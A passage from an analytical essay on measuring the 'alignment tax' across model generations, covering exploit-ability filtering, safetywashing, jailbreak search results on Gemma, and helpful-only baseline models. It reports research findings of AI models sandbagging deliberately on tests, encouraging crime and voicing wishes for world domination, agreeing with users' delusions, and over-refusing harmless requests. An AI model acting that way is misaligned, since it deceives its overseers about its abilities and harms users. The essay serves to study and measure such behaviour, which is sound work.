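A fair comparison therefore requires two models with the same base model and the same post-training, apart from the measure being tested. K3 and K3.1 Pro largely share a base model, yet comparing them would suggest that the filtered model gained 48 points, when the filter itself lowered its score by 9.5. OpenAI kept the other post-training constant in its controlled pair, but AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes the unfiltered Kimi model only as a similar version without the risk-reduction measures. If Moonshot replaced the security tasks with other training tasks, for example, the 9.5-point drop reflects the effect of the new tasks as well as the loss of the old ones.

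### Intended and collateral losses

Moonshot wanted the exploit score to fall, so the 9.5-point drop is an intended loss, meaning a reduction in the dangerous ability that the safety measure targets. It is not an alignment tax in the usual sense, because the tax includes only collateral losses, which are reductions in the model's ability to do legitimate work.

The formula T = U − Y gives the tax only when the test measures something the developer wants the model to do well. Suppose a stronger filter had cut the exploit score from 90.5% to 20% and left every other ability intact. The score would have dropped 70.5 points, but the tax would be zero. If the filter had also lowered the model's score on an ordinary programming test by 3 points, the tax on that test would be 3 points.

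People who defend software, like those who attack it, need to find its flaws and confirm that they are real. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot argues that open models can improve security by helping more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that receive little attention. For an organisation using K3.1 Pro in this way, some of the 9.5-point loss is collateral. We can't tell how much from the exploit score, because an attacker and a defender may need the model to solve the same task.

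Moonshot does not appear to have reported how much the filtering reduced K3.1 Pro's ordinary programming ability, if at all. That figure would come closest to a real alignment tax. AsiaOne relays the company's statement that the model retained general coding skills. Maier, whose account is more detailed, writes that Moonshot kept general coding tasks in the training, which is a reason to expect the skills to survive but does not show that they did. Some loss is plausible, since looking for security flaws is also practice in reading code closely. In both accounts, and in Constantin's, the only score for the unfiltered version is from the exploit test.

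The scores on legitimate work compare K3.1 Pro with K3 or with other companies' models. Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on an in-house test of long programming tasks, while K3 scored 55.95%. There is a similar improvement on Agent Arena, a ranking that uses real users' sessions to estimate how much better or worse a model does than the average one. 问舟 reports Agent Arena scores of +5.1% for K3.1 Pro, from more than 17,500 sessions, and +0.9% for K3.

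Customers doing ordinary work evidently got a better model, but these are again comparisons between releases, so they don't measure the alignment tax. The 48-point gain on the exploit test hid a 9.5-point loss, so a 5-point gain on the programming test could easily hide a 2-point loss.

Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same with-and-without comparison that Moonshot did. Running both versions on an ordinary programming test would be even more informative, and would take little extra work once both versions existed.

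## Whether the newer model is safer, and by how much

If Moonshot found that filtering lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on an ordinary programming test by 2 points, we would know the tax for that model. To compare it with the tax on the company's next model, we would also need to know how much safer filtering made each model. A lighter filter would probably lower the score less, but that would not be progress in safety methods.

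### Paying less or buying less

A developer can always lower its total alignment tax by doing less safety training, because the total is what it gives up for the model it releases. That is different from what it would have to give up to reach a stated level of safety.

Let s be that level, such as the percentage of a fixed set of harmful requests that a model handles safely. The price is

T(s) = U − Y(s),

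where Y(s) is the highest capability score the developer can get from a model with a safety level of at least s. Comparing T(s) for two generations at the same s gives their taxes at matched safety. The values below are invented:

| Safety level (s) | Tax, generation 1 | Tax, generation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1 | 2 |
| 95% | 4 | 5 |
| 99% | 12 | 6 |

Suppose the company releases its first model at 95% and its second at 85%. The total tax falls from 4 points to 2, yet safety became more expensive at both of those levels. The company pays less only because it bought less. With subscripts for the generations, the change in the total is

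T₂(s₂) − T₁(s₁) = [T₂(s₁) − T₁(s₁)] + [T₂(s₂) − T₂(s₁)].

The left-hand bracket is the change in the alignment tax at the old level of safety, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of moving to a new level. Here the tax at the old level rose by 1 point, and moving to a lower level of safety reduced it by 3 points, so the total tax fell by 2 points.

If the company instead trains its second model to 99%, the total tax rises from 4 points to 6, even though the first model's tax at 99% would have been 12. Whether the tax fell therefore depends on the safety level at which we compare the two models, and in this example the answer changes somewhere between 95% and 99%.

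The alignment tax can also change sharply with s in real models. For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained small open models further on particular tasks, which can weaken their safety training. They compared ordinary training with SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the resulting weight changes to preserve safe behaviour. They then gave each model 1,840 harmful requests and had a second model judge the answers.

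With ordinary training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved 68.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the judge marked 6.9% of its answers to the harmful requests as harmful. One SafeLoRA version cut the harmful answers to 3.2% and lost only 0.7 points in mathematics. The safest version cut them to 2.5% but lost 18.7 points. It gave about a dozen fewer harmful answers than the first version, a difference small enough to be chance. Reporting either version's alignment tax without its safety level would give a very misleading idea of how much SafeLoRA reduces capability.

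On a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, SafeLoRA raised the mathematics score from 72.8% to 79.1% and also reduced harmful answers, so the alignment tax was negative. The tax on one model is a poor predictor of the tax on another, even for the same method and task.

### One standard for both generations

Two models can be judged equally safe only if the same standard applies to both. In the invented example, the company could test its second model on easier prompts and report 97% instead of 85%. Readers would then wrongly conclude that the model was safer and had a lower alignment tax. A change in the rules can have a similar effect, as when OpenAI began to allow general answers that its earlier policy had treated as violations.

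Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found that AI safety has no shared reference points to make measurements comparable, as the freezing point of water does for temperature. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, only 79 explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard.

Safety also has more than one dimension. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying "safety" ability explained 47% of the variation between models, while three abilities explained 77%. The three were strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of what the paper calls contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness.

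Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that merely look harmful. The correlation was between −67% and −77%, where −100% means a perfect inverse relationship. A developer can therefore raise a model's refusal score by making it stricter, but the model will then refuse more harmless requests. If s counts only refusals of harmful requests, the tax has to include these wrongful refusals, or a stricter model will look like an improvement with no downside.

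*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that those for the same capability tend to rank models similarly, while those for the same safety concept do not. The safety benchmarks may still be good, since a concept such as harmlessness may have several independent parts. But a company with a dozen safety benchmarks to choose from can probably find some on which its new model improved.

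Whether a newer model looks safer can depend on the benchmark. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested two Llama models of the same size on benchmarks for agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. On AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, the safety score fell from 0.78 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.39 for the later Llama 3.3 70B. On R-Judge, in which a model reviews records of what other agents did, the share of harmless records correctly recognised rose from 0.11 to 0.28. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, so the exact figures are uncertain.

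### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some safety scores go up whenever a model becomes more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigates which ones. The title is the paper's term for presenting an improvement in capability as progress in safety.

They started with the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that its average was 0 and its standard deviation 1, then combined the results into one capability score for each model:

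C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.

Each z is a rescaled benchmark result, and each w is its weight. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results that varies most across models. That combination, called the first principal component, captured about 71% of the variation in the results. A model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others, so a single number summarised most of the difference between models.

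Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with capability is hard to tell apart from another capability test.

| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
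|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Quality of conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Users' preferences between models (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Social bias, three benchmarks | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, three benchmarks | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
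| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −87.5% to −81.1% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena were common tests of alignment with human preferences, and people mostly prefer answers from more capable models. Stronger models tended to be somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and much worse on sycophancy and dangerous knowledge. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability.

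The cause is sometimes in the formula itself. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure, and researchers often measure this with the Brier score, for which lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time, the expected score on a question is

(c − a)² + a(1 − a).

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A weak model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.24. A stronger model that is right 90% of the time and states 99% confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.098. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1% for a measure that keeps just the calibration term. They note that the Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration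 methods on one model. It becomes misleading when used to compare different models, such as successive generations.

A developer can raise some of its safety scores without doing any safety work, by training a more capable model. If those scores are the evidence that a new release is safer, it is unsurprising that they rose along with capability, because they partly measure it.

Safety gains that come from greater capability can still be real. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions because it knows more misleads fewer people. If a stronger base model reaches the required s with no safety training, T(s) is zero and the alignment tax has fallen for that kind of safety. A correlation between capability and safety scores across models doesn't show what caused a high safety score, since companies with the strongest models may also do the most safety training. It also doesn't measure how much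 safety improved. Models could rank in the same order on safety and capability while safety scores rose by only a tenth of a point per generation.

Ren and colleagues conclude more narrowly that capability does not by itself reduce overall risk, because a model that makes fewer mistakes may also be more useful to someone planning an attack. Later evidence suggests that capability helps with some kinds of safety and not others. Wang and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge tests. Across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, capability had a correlation of 60% with success at multi-step retail tasks, but −44% with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −16% when they added 19 more models, so it is uncertain whether more capable models are worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks. Models with similar knowledge scores still differed in safety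 depending on which company made them, which suggests that developers' choices matter a good deal.

### What happened between actual generations

Safety does not always rise from one release to the next. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. Mitra ran an automated search three times per model for prompts that got past its safety training, and a small language model judged the answers. Mitra also tried 400 standard harmful prompts without any search.

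| Gemma generation | Parameters | Harmful answers after search | All non-refusals after search | Harmful answers to standard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 billion | 21.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 9 billion | 19.0% | 45.5% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 12 billion | 33.7% | 68.7% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 31 billion | 12.3% | 33.9% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was the least safe generation and Gemma 4 the safest. Each of the three searches on Gemma 3 succeeded more often than any search on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But three runs per model are too few for statistical significance, and a larger judge confirmed only 74% of the harmful labels it checked. The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact rates.

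The first version of Mitra's paper counted every non-refusal as a successful attack. The November 2026 revision counts a non-refusal only if the judge also finds the answer harmful. This hardly changed the order of the generations, but it did change the size of the differences between them. Between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, non-refusals fell by 14 percentage points, while harmful answers fell by only 2, too little to distinguish from no change. Someone estimating the alignment tax would therefore have judged Gemma 2 substantially safer than Gemma 1 under the old standard, but almost no safer under the new one.

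The overall rate can also hide opposite changes in different kinds of harm. From Gemma 2 to Gemma 4, success on cybercrime prompts fell from 47% to 2%, while success on misinformation prompts rose from 17% to 53%. Both rates varied widely between some runs. Still, using a single s would mean treating these changes as if they could cancel out.

Even when every generation gets identical prompts, an old collection of attacks can make a new model look much safer than it is. Mitra found that prompts developed by attacking the other generations produced harmful answers from Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, compared with 33.7% for prompts developed by attacking Gemma 3 itself. A fair standard may therefore need to give every model the same amount of fresh attack effort as well as the same prompts.

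Mitra suggests that adding image input to Gemma 3 may have disrupted its safety training, though Gemma 4 also accepts images. Greater capability could also be the cause, because a stronger model may give more harmful answers when an attack succeeds. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of models from four companies on the same 726 prompts. Professional testers wrote the prompts, half text only and half with an image. People who didn't know which model had answered rated the harmfulness of the answers, giving 82,256 ratings in total.

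| Older model → newer model | Attack success, older | Attack success, newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

The two safest families became less safe, and the other two improved slightly. The paper's text gives lower rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 than its table does, which would make both increases larger. Different people rated the two generations, so some of the change could come from stricter or more lenient raters. But a uniform shift in strictness can't explain the whole pattern, because the families moved in different directions.

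The newer GPT and Claude models also refused much less often. Some of the extra harmful answers may come from the models being more willing to help. If so, these companies chose a different balance between safety and usefulness, which would lower their total tax without reducing how much usefulness they lose for a given level of safety. For GPT, the increase in harmful answers came entirely from prompts with images, where attack success rose from 9% to 27%, while on text-only prompts it fell from 30% to 26%.

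OpenAI's own reviewers had rated GPT-5 Thinking safer than o3. Both results can be right, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with a different predecessor and used prompts from ordinary ChatGPT traffic. A claim that a model is safer than the last one means little unless it specifies the predecessor and the test.

Newer models did better in other tests from 2026. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that newer Claude and GPT models committed consistently fewer violations, while the trend for Gemini and Qwen was less clear. Ford and colleagues found nearly the reverse for the families that both studies cover. In the agent tests of *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash Preview was much safer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the size of such improvements varied between families.

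The most extensive of these comparisons covers the security of model-written code. For *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) had 32 models from seven families write 380,800 programs, then tested whether each program worked and whether it withstood attack. In every family, the newest models wrote more programs that passed both tests than the oldest did. This is good evidence that the newer model is often safer.

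Even there, how much safer the newer model is depends on the measure. Santos de Moura and colleagues also measured the gap between how often a model's code works and how often it both works and is secure. No model family closed this gap, and Google's newest models did not narrow it significantly when they had one attempt per task, because working code increased almost as fast as secure code. The newest models also reintroduced some kinds of flaw that their predecessors had avoided.

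### Grounding safety scores in capability

A change in capability can distort a safety score in either direction. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, and it began replying with a single letter even to dangerous requests. A reply of "C" gives no harmful help, but the judge marked many such replies as unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% before the training to 49% after it, which reflected a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety.

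AgentHarm has the opposite weakness, because an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails gets credit for safety. A successor that is equally willing to commit fraud but more competent gets a lower safety score.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose that researchers who adapt a model first set a specific goal for what it must be able to do, then choose training settings that serve this goal, and then measure safety on the resulting model. Researchers should also check that the model's answers are coherent before trusting an automated judge. Otherwise, two studies can reach different conclusions about a safety method only because they trained their models for different lengths of time or adjusted different parts of the network.

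The proposal concerns people who adapt small open models, but the problem is at least as serious when comparing model generations, which usually differ more in capability. The proposal also complements matched safety, where T(s) measures how much capability the developer lost at a fixed level of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues instead start from a capability goal and measure how safe the model is. Both approaches require safety and capability results for the same version of a model, so a company can't combine the safety score of a cautious version with the programming score of a less cautious one.

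Choosing a capability goal does not settle which safety test to use. After training on the school mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers less often than the original on one set of requests but more often on another, although the same judge assessed both sets.

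## Which model counts as the one without safety training

The measured alignment tax depends on which model serves as the baseline without safety training, even when two generations are compared at the same level of safety. The baseline may be the base model, a model trained to follow instructions without any safety data, or a helpful-only model, which its developer trained to comply with requests but not to avoid harm. The same released model can have a large negative tax against one baseline and a positive tax against another.

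A safety-trained model with its refusals removed is a poor substitute for a model that never had safety training, because it keeps any loss of ability that the training caused, and removing the refusals can damage its abilities further.

### The raw base model

The base model has had no safety training, and developers of open models often publish it, so it is the easiest stand-in to get. But it has had no instruction or reasoning training either. If B is its score on a capability test, then

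B − Y = T − (U − B).

The term in brackets is the improvement from training for usefulness. Suppose a base model solves 40% of a set of programming problems, instruction and reasoning training alone would raise this to 72%, and the released model solves 70%. The tax is 72 − 70 = 2 points. Someone who used the base model in place of U would get a tax of 40 − 70 = −30 points, and might conclude that safety training had added 30 points.

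This error can also create a false trend. Post-training has become a larger source of new ability, so U − B has probably been growing. If it grows from 32 points to 50 in the next generation while the tax stays at 2, B − Y falls from −30 to −48, which looks like an 18-point drop in the tax.

A base model's score also depends heavily on how the researcher asks the question, since the model may not try to answer it. Researchers can put worked examples in the prompt to show what they want. Tice and colleagues also added a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of multiple-choice questions late in pretraining to familiarize their models with the test format.

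The raw model is the right comparison when a developer applies the safety measure directly to it, as Askell and colleagues did with their prompt.

### Did alignment make GPT-4 more capable?

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post, compares OpenAI's GPT-4 with its base model, GPT-4-base. GPT-4 is far more useful and far more aligned, which the post presents as the opposite of what one would expect from an alignment tax. It attributes both improvements to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on people's preferences that was also AE Studio's main example. If RLHF made models worse at their tasks, companies that care little about alignment would presumably have dropped it.

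A commenter replied that the people who judge answers in RLHF usually prefer those that are both helpful and harmless, so the model learns both at once. The commenter very much doubted that capabilities would suffer if a developer told the judges to reward only helpfulness, and thought capabilities would probably improve. On this view, most of GPT-4's lead over GPT-4-base is U − B, and the tax is the capability lost by also rewarding harmlessness.

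The commenter gave another example, an AI agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. Checking whether the action will work makes the agent more capable. Also checking whether it is ethical takes slightly longer. The method as a whole improves performance, but the ethical check has a small positive alignment tax.

The post's writers answered that some techniques improve alignment or capability depending on how a developer uses them, while others inherently improve both. They considered RLHF the best example of the second kind. They also objected to treating refusals as the main issue, since GPT-4-base and GPT-4 differ in far more than whether the model will use rude words.

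The commenter is right that GPT-4 being better than its base model is not evidence of a negative alignment tax. Nobody disputes that GPT-4 gained a great deal. The disagreement is about how large the gain would have been if the judges had rewarded only helpfulness, and comparing the two models can't show that because neither was trained that way.

A better argument for a negative tax, which doesn't depend on GPT-4, is that the same behaviour sometimes makes a model both safer and more useful. A model that invents a legal precedent is more dangerous and less useful than one that admits it can't find any, so training against invention should raise the score on a test that penalises false answers. The post also cites process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, and credits it for better reasoning in OpenAI's o1 models and a fourfold improvement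 on a difficult test of resistance to jailbreaks. However, this comparison is between releases, so it can't isolate the method's effect.

Safe completion is a more recent candidate for a negative tax, but OpenAI's controlled experiment compared it only with refusal training. Testing for a negative tax would require a third version of the model, rewarded for helpfulness alone (r = h) instead of helpfulness times safety (r = h × s). If that version did worse at ordinary work than the safe-completion version, safety training would have added ability.

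The choice of comparison model also depends on which training we count as safety training and which as usefulness training. Suppose training a model not to invent facts raises its score by 3 points, and training it to refuse dangerous requests lowers it by 2. If we count both as safety training, the tax is −1. If we count the training against invention as usefulness training, the comparison model gets it too, and the tax is 2. Either choice is defensible, but a developer that switches between them from one model generation to the next will see the tax change for reasons unrelated to its methods.

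Even if the total alignment tax were reliably negative, developers would still have an incentive to skip some safety measures. Another commenter argued that if 90% of alignment methods increased capabilities cost-effectively and 10% did not, there would still be an alignment tax, because the term usually refers to the methods that don't. If nine safety measures each add 1 point of capability and a tenth removes 5, the total tax is −4, but a developer can gain 5 points by dropping the tenth. The post accepts that a negative tax would leave some choices between a little more performance and a little more alignment. Its writers also agreed with a third commenter that alignment work can make AI more useful on average without making safe advanced AI easier to build than dangerous AI.

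### A model given no safety data

The best fit for the definition of U is a model with the same base and the same instruction and reasoning training, but no safety examples. The developer makes it by leaving those examples out, so there is no safety training to undo afterwards.

The safety training in some recipes is easy to identify. Tice and colleagues used a post-training recipe whose safety examples come from three named collections, so anyone repeating the work could omit them. Human preferences are harder to separate, because a person may prefer an answer for being clearer, more accurate and less offensive. The commenter who criticised the GPT-4 example noted that people will probably judge both quality and offensiveness unless told which to consider, so separating the two would take extra work.

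A model can also behave safely without any safety data. In an experiment in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, researchers trained open base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics conversations. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, and some often refused harmful requests, although this training included no examples of refusal.

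Base models that refuse requests probably learned to do so from the pretraining text, which may include conversations with AI assistants and descriptions of how assistants behave. Tice and colleagues found that such text can affect behaviour. Before any post-training, their base model trained on ordinary text chose the unsafe action 45% of the time on one set of test scenarios, compared with 31% for the one trained without documents discussing AI.

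Any capability lost through refusals that a model picked up this way is already missing from U. T then measures only the loss added by the developer's own safety training. That is the right quantity for a developer deciding whether to do that training, but it is not the full difference between a safe model and one with no tendency to refuse. Newer base models have probably been trained on more text from AI assistants, so the inherited tendency to refuse may also grow from one generation to the next. The developer's safety training would then have less to change, and T could fall without any improvement in the training itself.

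### Helpful-only snapshots at Anthropic

Companies make helpful-only models mainly to test dangerous abilities, because a model that refuses to discuss viruses will fail a virology exam no matter how much it knows. Anthropic's system cards show that helpful-only models exist for successive generations, but also why their published scores don't measure the alignment tax.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested several snapshots (copies of the model from different points in its training). Some were helpful-only, and others had received broad safety training. Different snapshots did best in different areas, such as cybersecurity or weapons-related knowledge. To be cautious, Anthropic combined the scores from all the snapshots, and for many dangerous abilities it used the highest-scoring snapshot.

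Using the best score from several helpful-only snapshots makes sense for judging risk, because the company wants to know the most the model might be able to do, but it would distort a measurement of the tax. Suppose four snapshots have the same ability, but chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the four will score about 2 points above their average. Comparing that score with a single result from the final model would suggest a tax of about 2 points even if safety training had not reduced the model's ability.

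For Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic ran some biology and chemistry tests on an earlier helpful-only version and others on the final model. The company said it had not directly compared the two, but expected their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. They may well be, but broadly similar models can still differ by the few points that a typical tax would involve. Comparing an earlier version with the final model can also hide a tax. If the final model gained 3 points from later training and lost 3 to safety training, the two versions would score the same and the tax would appear to be zero.

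The helpful-only versions also did not always try their best. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. It saw similar behaviour in the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, but did not think this significantly affected its conclusions in either case. Expert testers of Mythos 5.1 also encountered overoptimistic plans and figures that turned out to be guesses, and Anthropic thought such problems might be more pronounced in the helpful-only version.

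"Helpful-only" may not describe the same thing each time. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had removed safeguards and other harmlessness training, while for Claude Opus 5.5 it described a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training". The difference may only be in the wording. But if one generation's comparison model had no safety training and the next generation's had some, the measured tax would probably shrink for that reason alone.

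Opus 5.5's system card comes close to comparing U across models. In a simulated influence campaign, its helpful-only variant was more capable than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic had also used helpful-only versions of those two models for this kind of test. But Anthropic does not want its released models to run covert influence campaigns. As Anthropic reported for Opus 5, the fully trained model refused to take part, so nearly all of the difference between it and the helpful-only version is an intended loss. To find the tax, Anthropic would have to give both versions the same tests of legitimate work. It already supplies some outside testers with versions of a model with and without harmlessness training, so those testers could also make this comparison.

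### What helpful-only training does to a model

The Anthropic Fellows and MATS study looked at whether models trained to comply with everything change in other ways. The researchers began with five existing models. Three were helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two were Jinx, a helpful-only version of an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and another Qwen model with its refusals removed.

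Jinx behaved the worst. Its answers to a short set of open-ended questions encouraged users to do dangerous or criminal things and included wishes for world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more rarely, mostly by expressing a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. The problem with helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 was that it often still refused harmful requests. Most of the models also agreed with users who described delusions.

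To test whether the training was responsible, the researchers made their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They trained the models on examples of compliance with harmful requests, along with mathematics problems meant to preserve their general abilities. Many of the same faults appeared, and misalignment generally increased as training continued.

Any further training can change a model's behaviour, so the researchers also trained control models, replacing the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data. These models rarely complied with harmful requests and did not become egregiously misaligned, which is good evidence that the compliance examples caused the change. The result fits earlier findings on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

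One side effect, deliberately doing badly on a task (sandbagging), can directly lower a capability score. The researchers gave models simple arithmetic problems, a goal, and information suggesting that doing well would interfere with that goal. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the ordinary version. The ordinary version often recognised the situation as a test and rejected the premise, while the helpful-only version put its assigned goal ahead of accuracy. The other existing helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts, or less.

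The researchers reduced many of these problems with character training. They wrote a description of a coherent helpful-only assistant and trained models on conversations about its principles. These models showed less misalignment and better followed an instruction to refuse harmful requests, but they still often agreed with users' delusions. When the researchers added synthetic documents based on the description, the models sandbagged significantly more than ordinary models, occasionally even when they had no assigned goal.

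A helpful-only model is therefore not a neutral version of the released model with the safety training taken out. Let H be its capability score and e the effect of teaching it to comply, so that H = U + e. The measured difference is then

H − Y = T + e.

If the alignment tax is 3 points and compliance training lowers the helpful-only model's score by 2, the measured tax is 1 point. Between generations, the measured tax changes by ΔT + Δe, where T is the actual tax and e is the effect of compliance training on the helpful-only model's score. A developer that improves its helpful-only recipe can therefore seem to have changed the alignment tax. The helpful-only versions of Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had very different faults, so assuming e was the same for both would be risky.

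On an ordinary programming test, e may be close to zero. The study was mainly about behaviour, and the sandbagging appeared in an artificial situation that gave the model a reason to do badly. But an e of 1 or 2 points would matter, because the tax may be only a few points. A developer can avoid the problem by leaving safety data out of the original training instead of adding compliance training afterwards.

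Helpful-only models may also respond differently to later training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward versions of its o3-mini model for giving incorrect information or writing insecure code. Both the ordinary and helpful-only versions became more broadly misaligned, but the effect was stronger in the helpful-only version. A developer that splits a model into two versions and then gives both the same reasoning training therefore can't assume that the training affects them equally.

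### Safety built into pretraining

When a developer adds safety training only after pretraining, the models with and without it can share a base model. In Tice and colleagues' main experiment, the synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems were in the pretraining text from the start, so the two models had no shared base. The researchers therefore needed a second pretraining run on ordinary text to find U.

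The documents' effect on safety persisted after all the models had gone through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made unsafe choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the extra documents.

Tice and colleagues also measured capability after post-training. They included two versions that got the documents only near the end of base model training:

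| Test | Ordinary text | Documents throughout | Documents in last 9% | Documents in last 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven tests | 49% | 45% | 47% | 47% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53% | 51% | 47% | 47% |
| School science (ARC Easy) | 85% | 74% | 83% | 83% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 66% | 55% | 58% | 63% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 35% | 30% | 37% | 36% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 62% | 62% | 62% | 61% |

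Tice and colleagues describe the tax as minimal, which is a fair summary of the averages. But the model trained on the documents throughout lost 11 points in both school science and physical common sense. The versions trained on them late kept most of the science score and did slightly better than the ordinary model in mathematics, but lost 6 points in general knowledge. A developer who cares about one of these abilities would want to see its score as well as the average.

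The differences may not all be due to the safety documents. Tice and colleagues could train each version only once, so they don't know how much the scores would vary between runs. The order of the data also differed between the ordinary run and the run with documents throughout. The ordinary text collection had been tuned to do well on several of these benchmarks, so adding almost any other text might lower the scores. A run with the same number of synthetic documents about gardening would help separate the effect of the safety content from that of adding untuned text.

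The version that got the documents in the last 9% of training shares an earlier checkpoint, or saved copy, with the ordinary model, so most of their pretraining is identical. This makes the comparison cleaner and avoids repeating the whole run. Adding the documents late kept most of the benefit. After post-training, the version that got them in the last 1% made unsafe choices 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the version that got them throughout. But the last-1% version trained on a billion more tokens than the ordinary model, half of them repeated from earlier data. For an exact comparison, the ordinary model would need a billion extra tokens of ordinary text.

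None of these comparisons measures the full tax, because every model in the table also had safety examples in its post-training. The 4-point difference is the drop from adding the documents to a model that also gets ordinary safety training. To measure the full tax, Tice and colleagues would need to compare against a model with neither the documents nor the safety examples.

This matters for trends if developers start moving safety work into pretraining. Suppose the first generation's safety training all happens in post-training and lowers performance by 4 points. For the second generation, the developer adds safety documents to the pretraining text, which lowers performance by 3 points, and then needs only light safety training, which lowers it by another 2. Comparing two models built from the second generation's base, one with the light safety training and one without, would show a tax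 of 2 points, half the earlier figure, even though the full tax had risen to 5.

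## What same-base comparisons have found

Researchers often measure the alignment tax by testing one open model before and after safety training. The starting model is seldom a base model in the strict sense, because it has usually already learned to follow instructions or to reason. But both versions come from the same starting model, so a large difference in their scores must come from the added training.

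These experiments show that safety training can reduce a model's abilities. The reported losses range from nothing to two thirds of a model's average score, and much of the variation comes from how the researchers did the training.

### Early losses from preference training

The best-known early case is the loss on standard language tests that OpenAI saw in InstructGPT (2022). Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, followed a similar procedure with OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it to follow instructions, then used RLHF to make it more helpful and harmless. During RLHF, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a second model scored them, and the researchers trained the first model on the best ones. They measured the tax against the model as it stood after instruction training, so both versions had the same instruction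 training.

As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at reading comprehension and at translating French into English. Its score on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. The measured tax therefore depended on when the researchers stopped training, and for common sense it was negative early on. Because the reward covered helpfulness as well as harmlessness, we can't attribute the whole decline to safety.

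### Two safety datasets on one reasoning model

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Safety Tax*. Their main model, s1.1-32B, is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained to reason. That training had made it much better at hard problems but much less safe.

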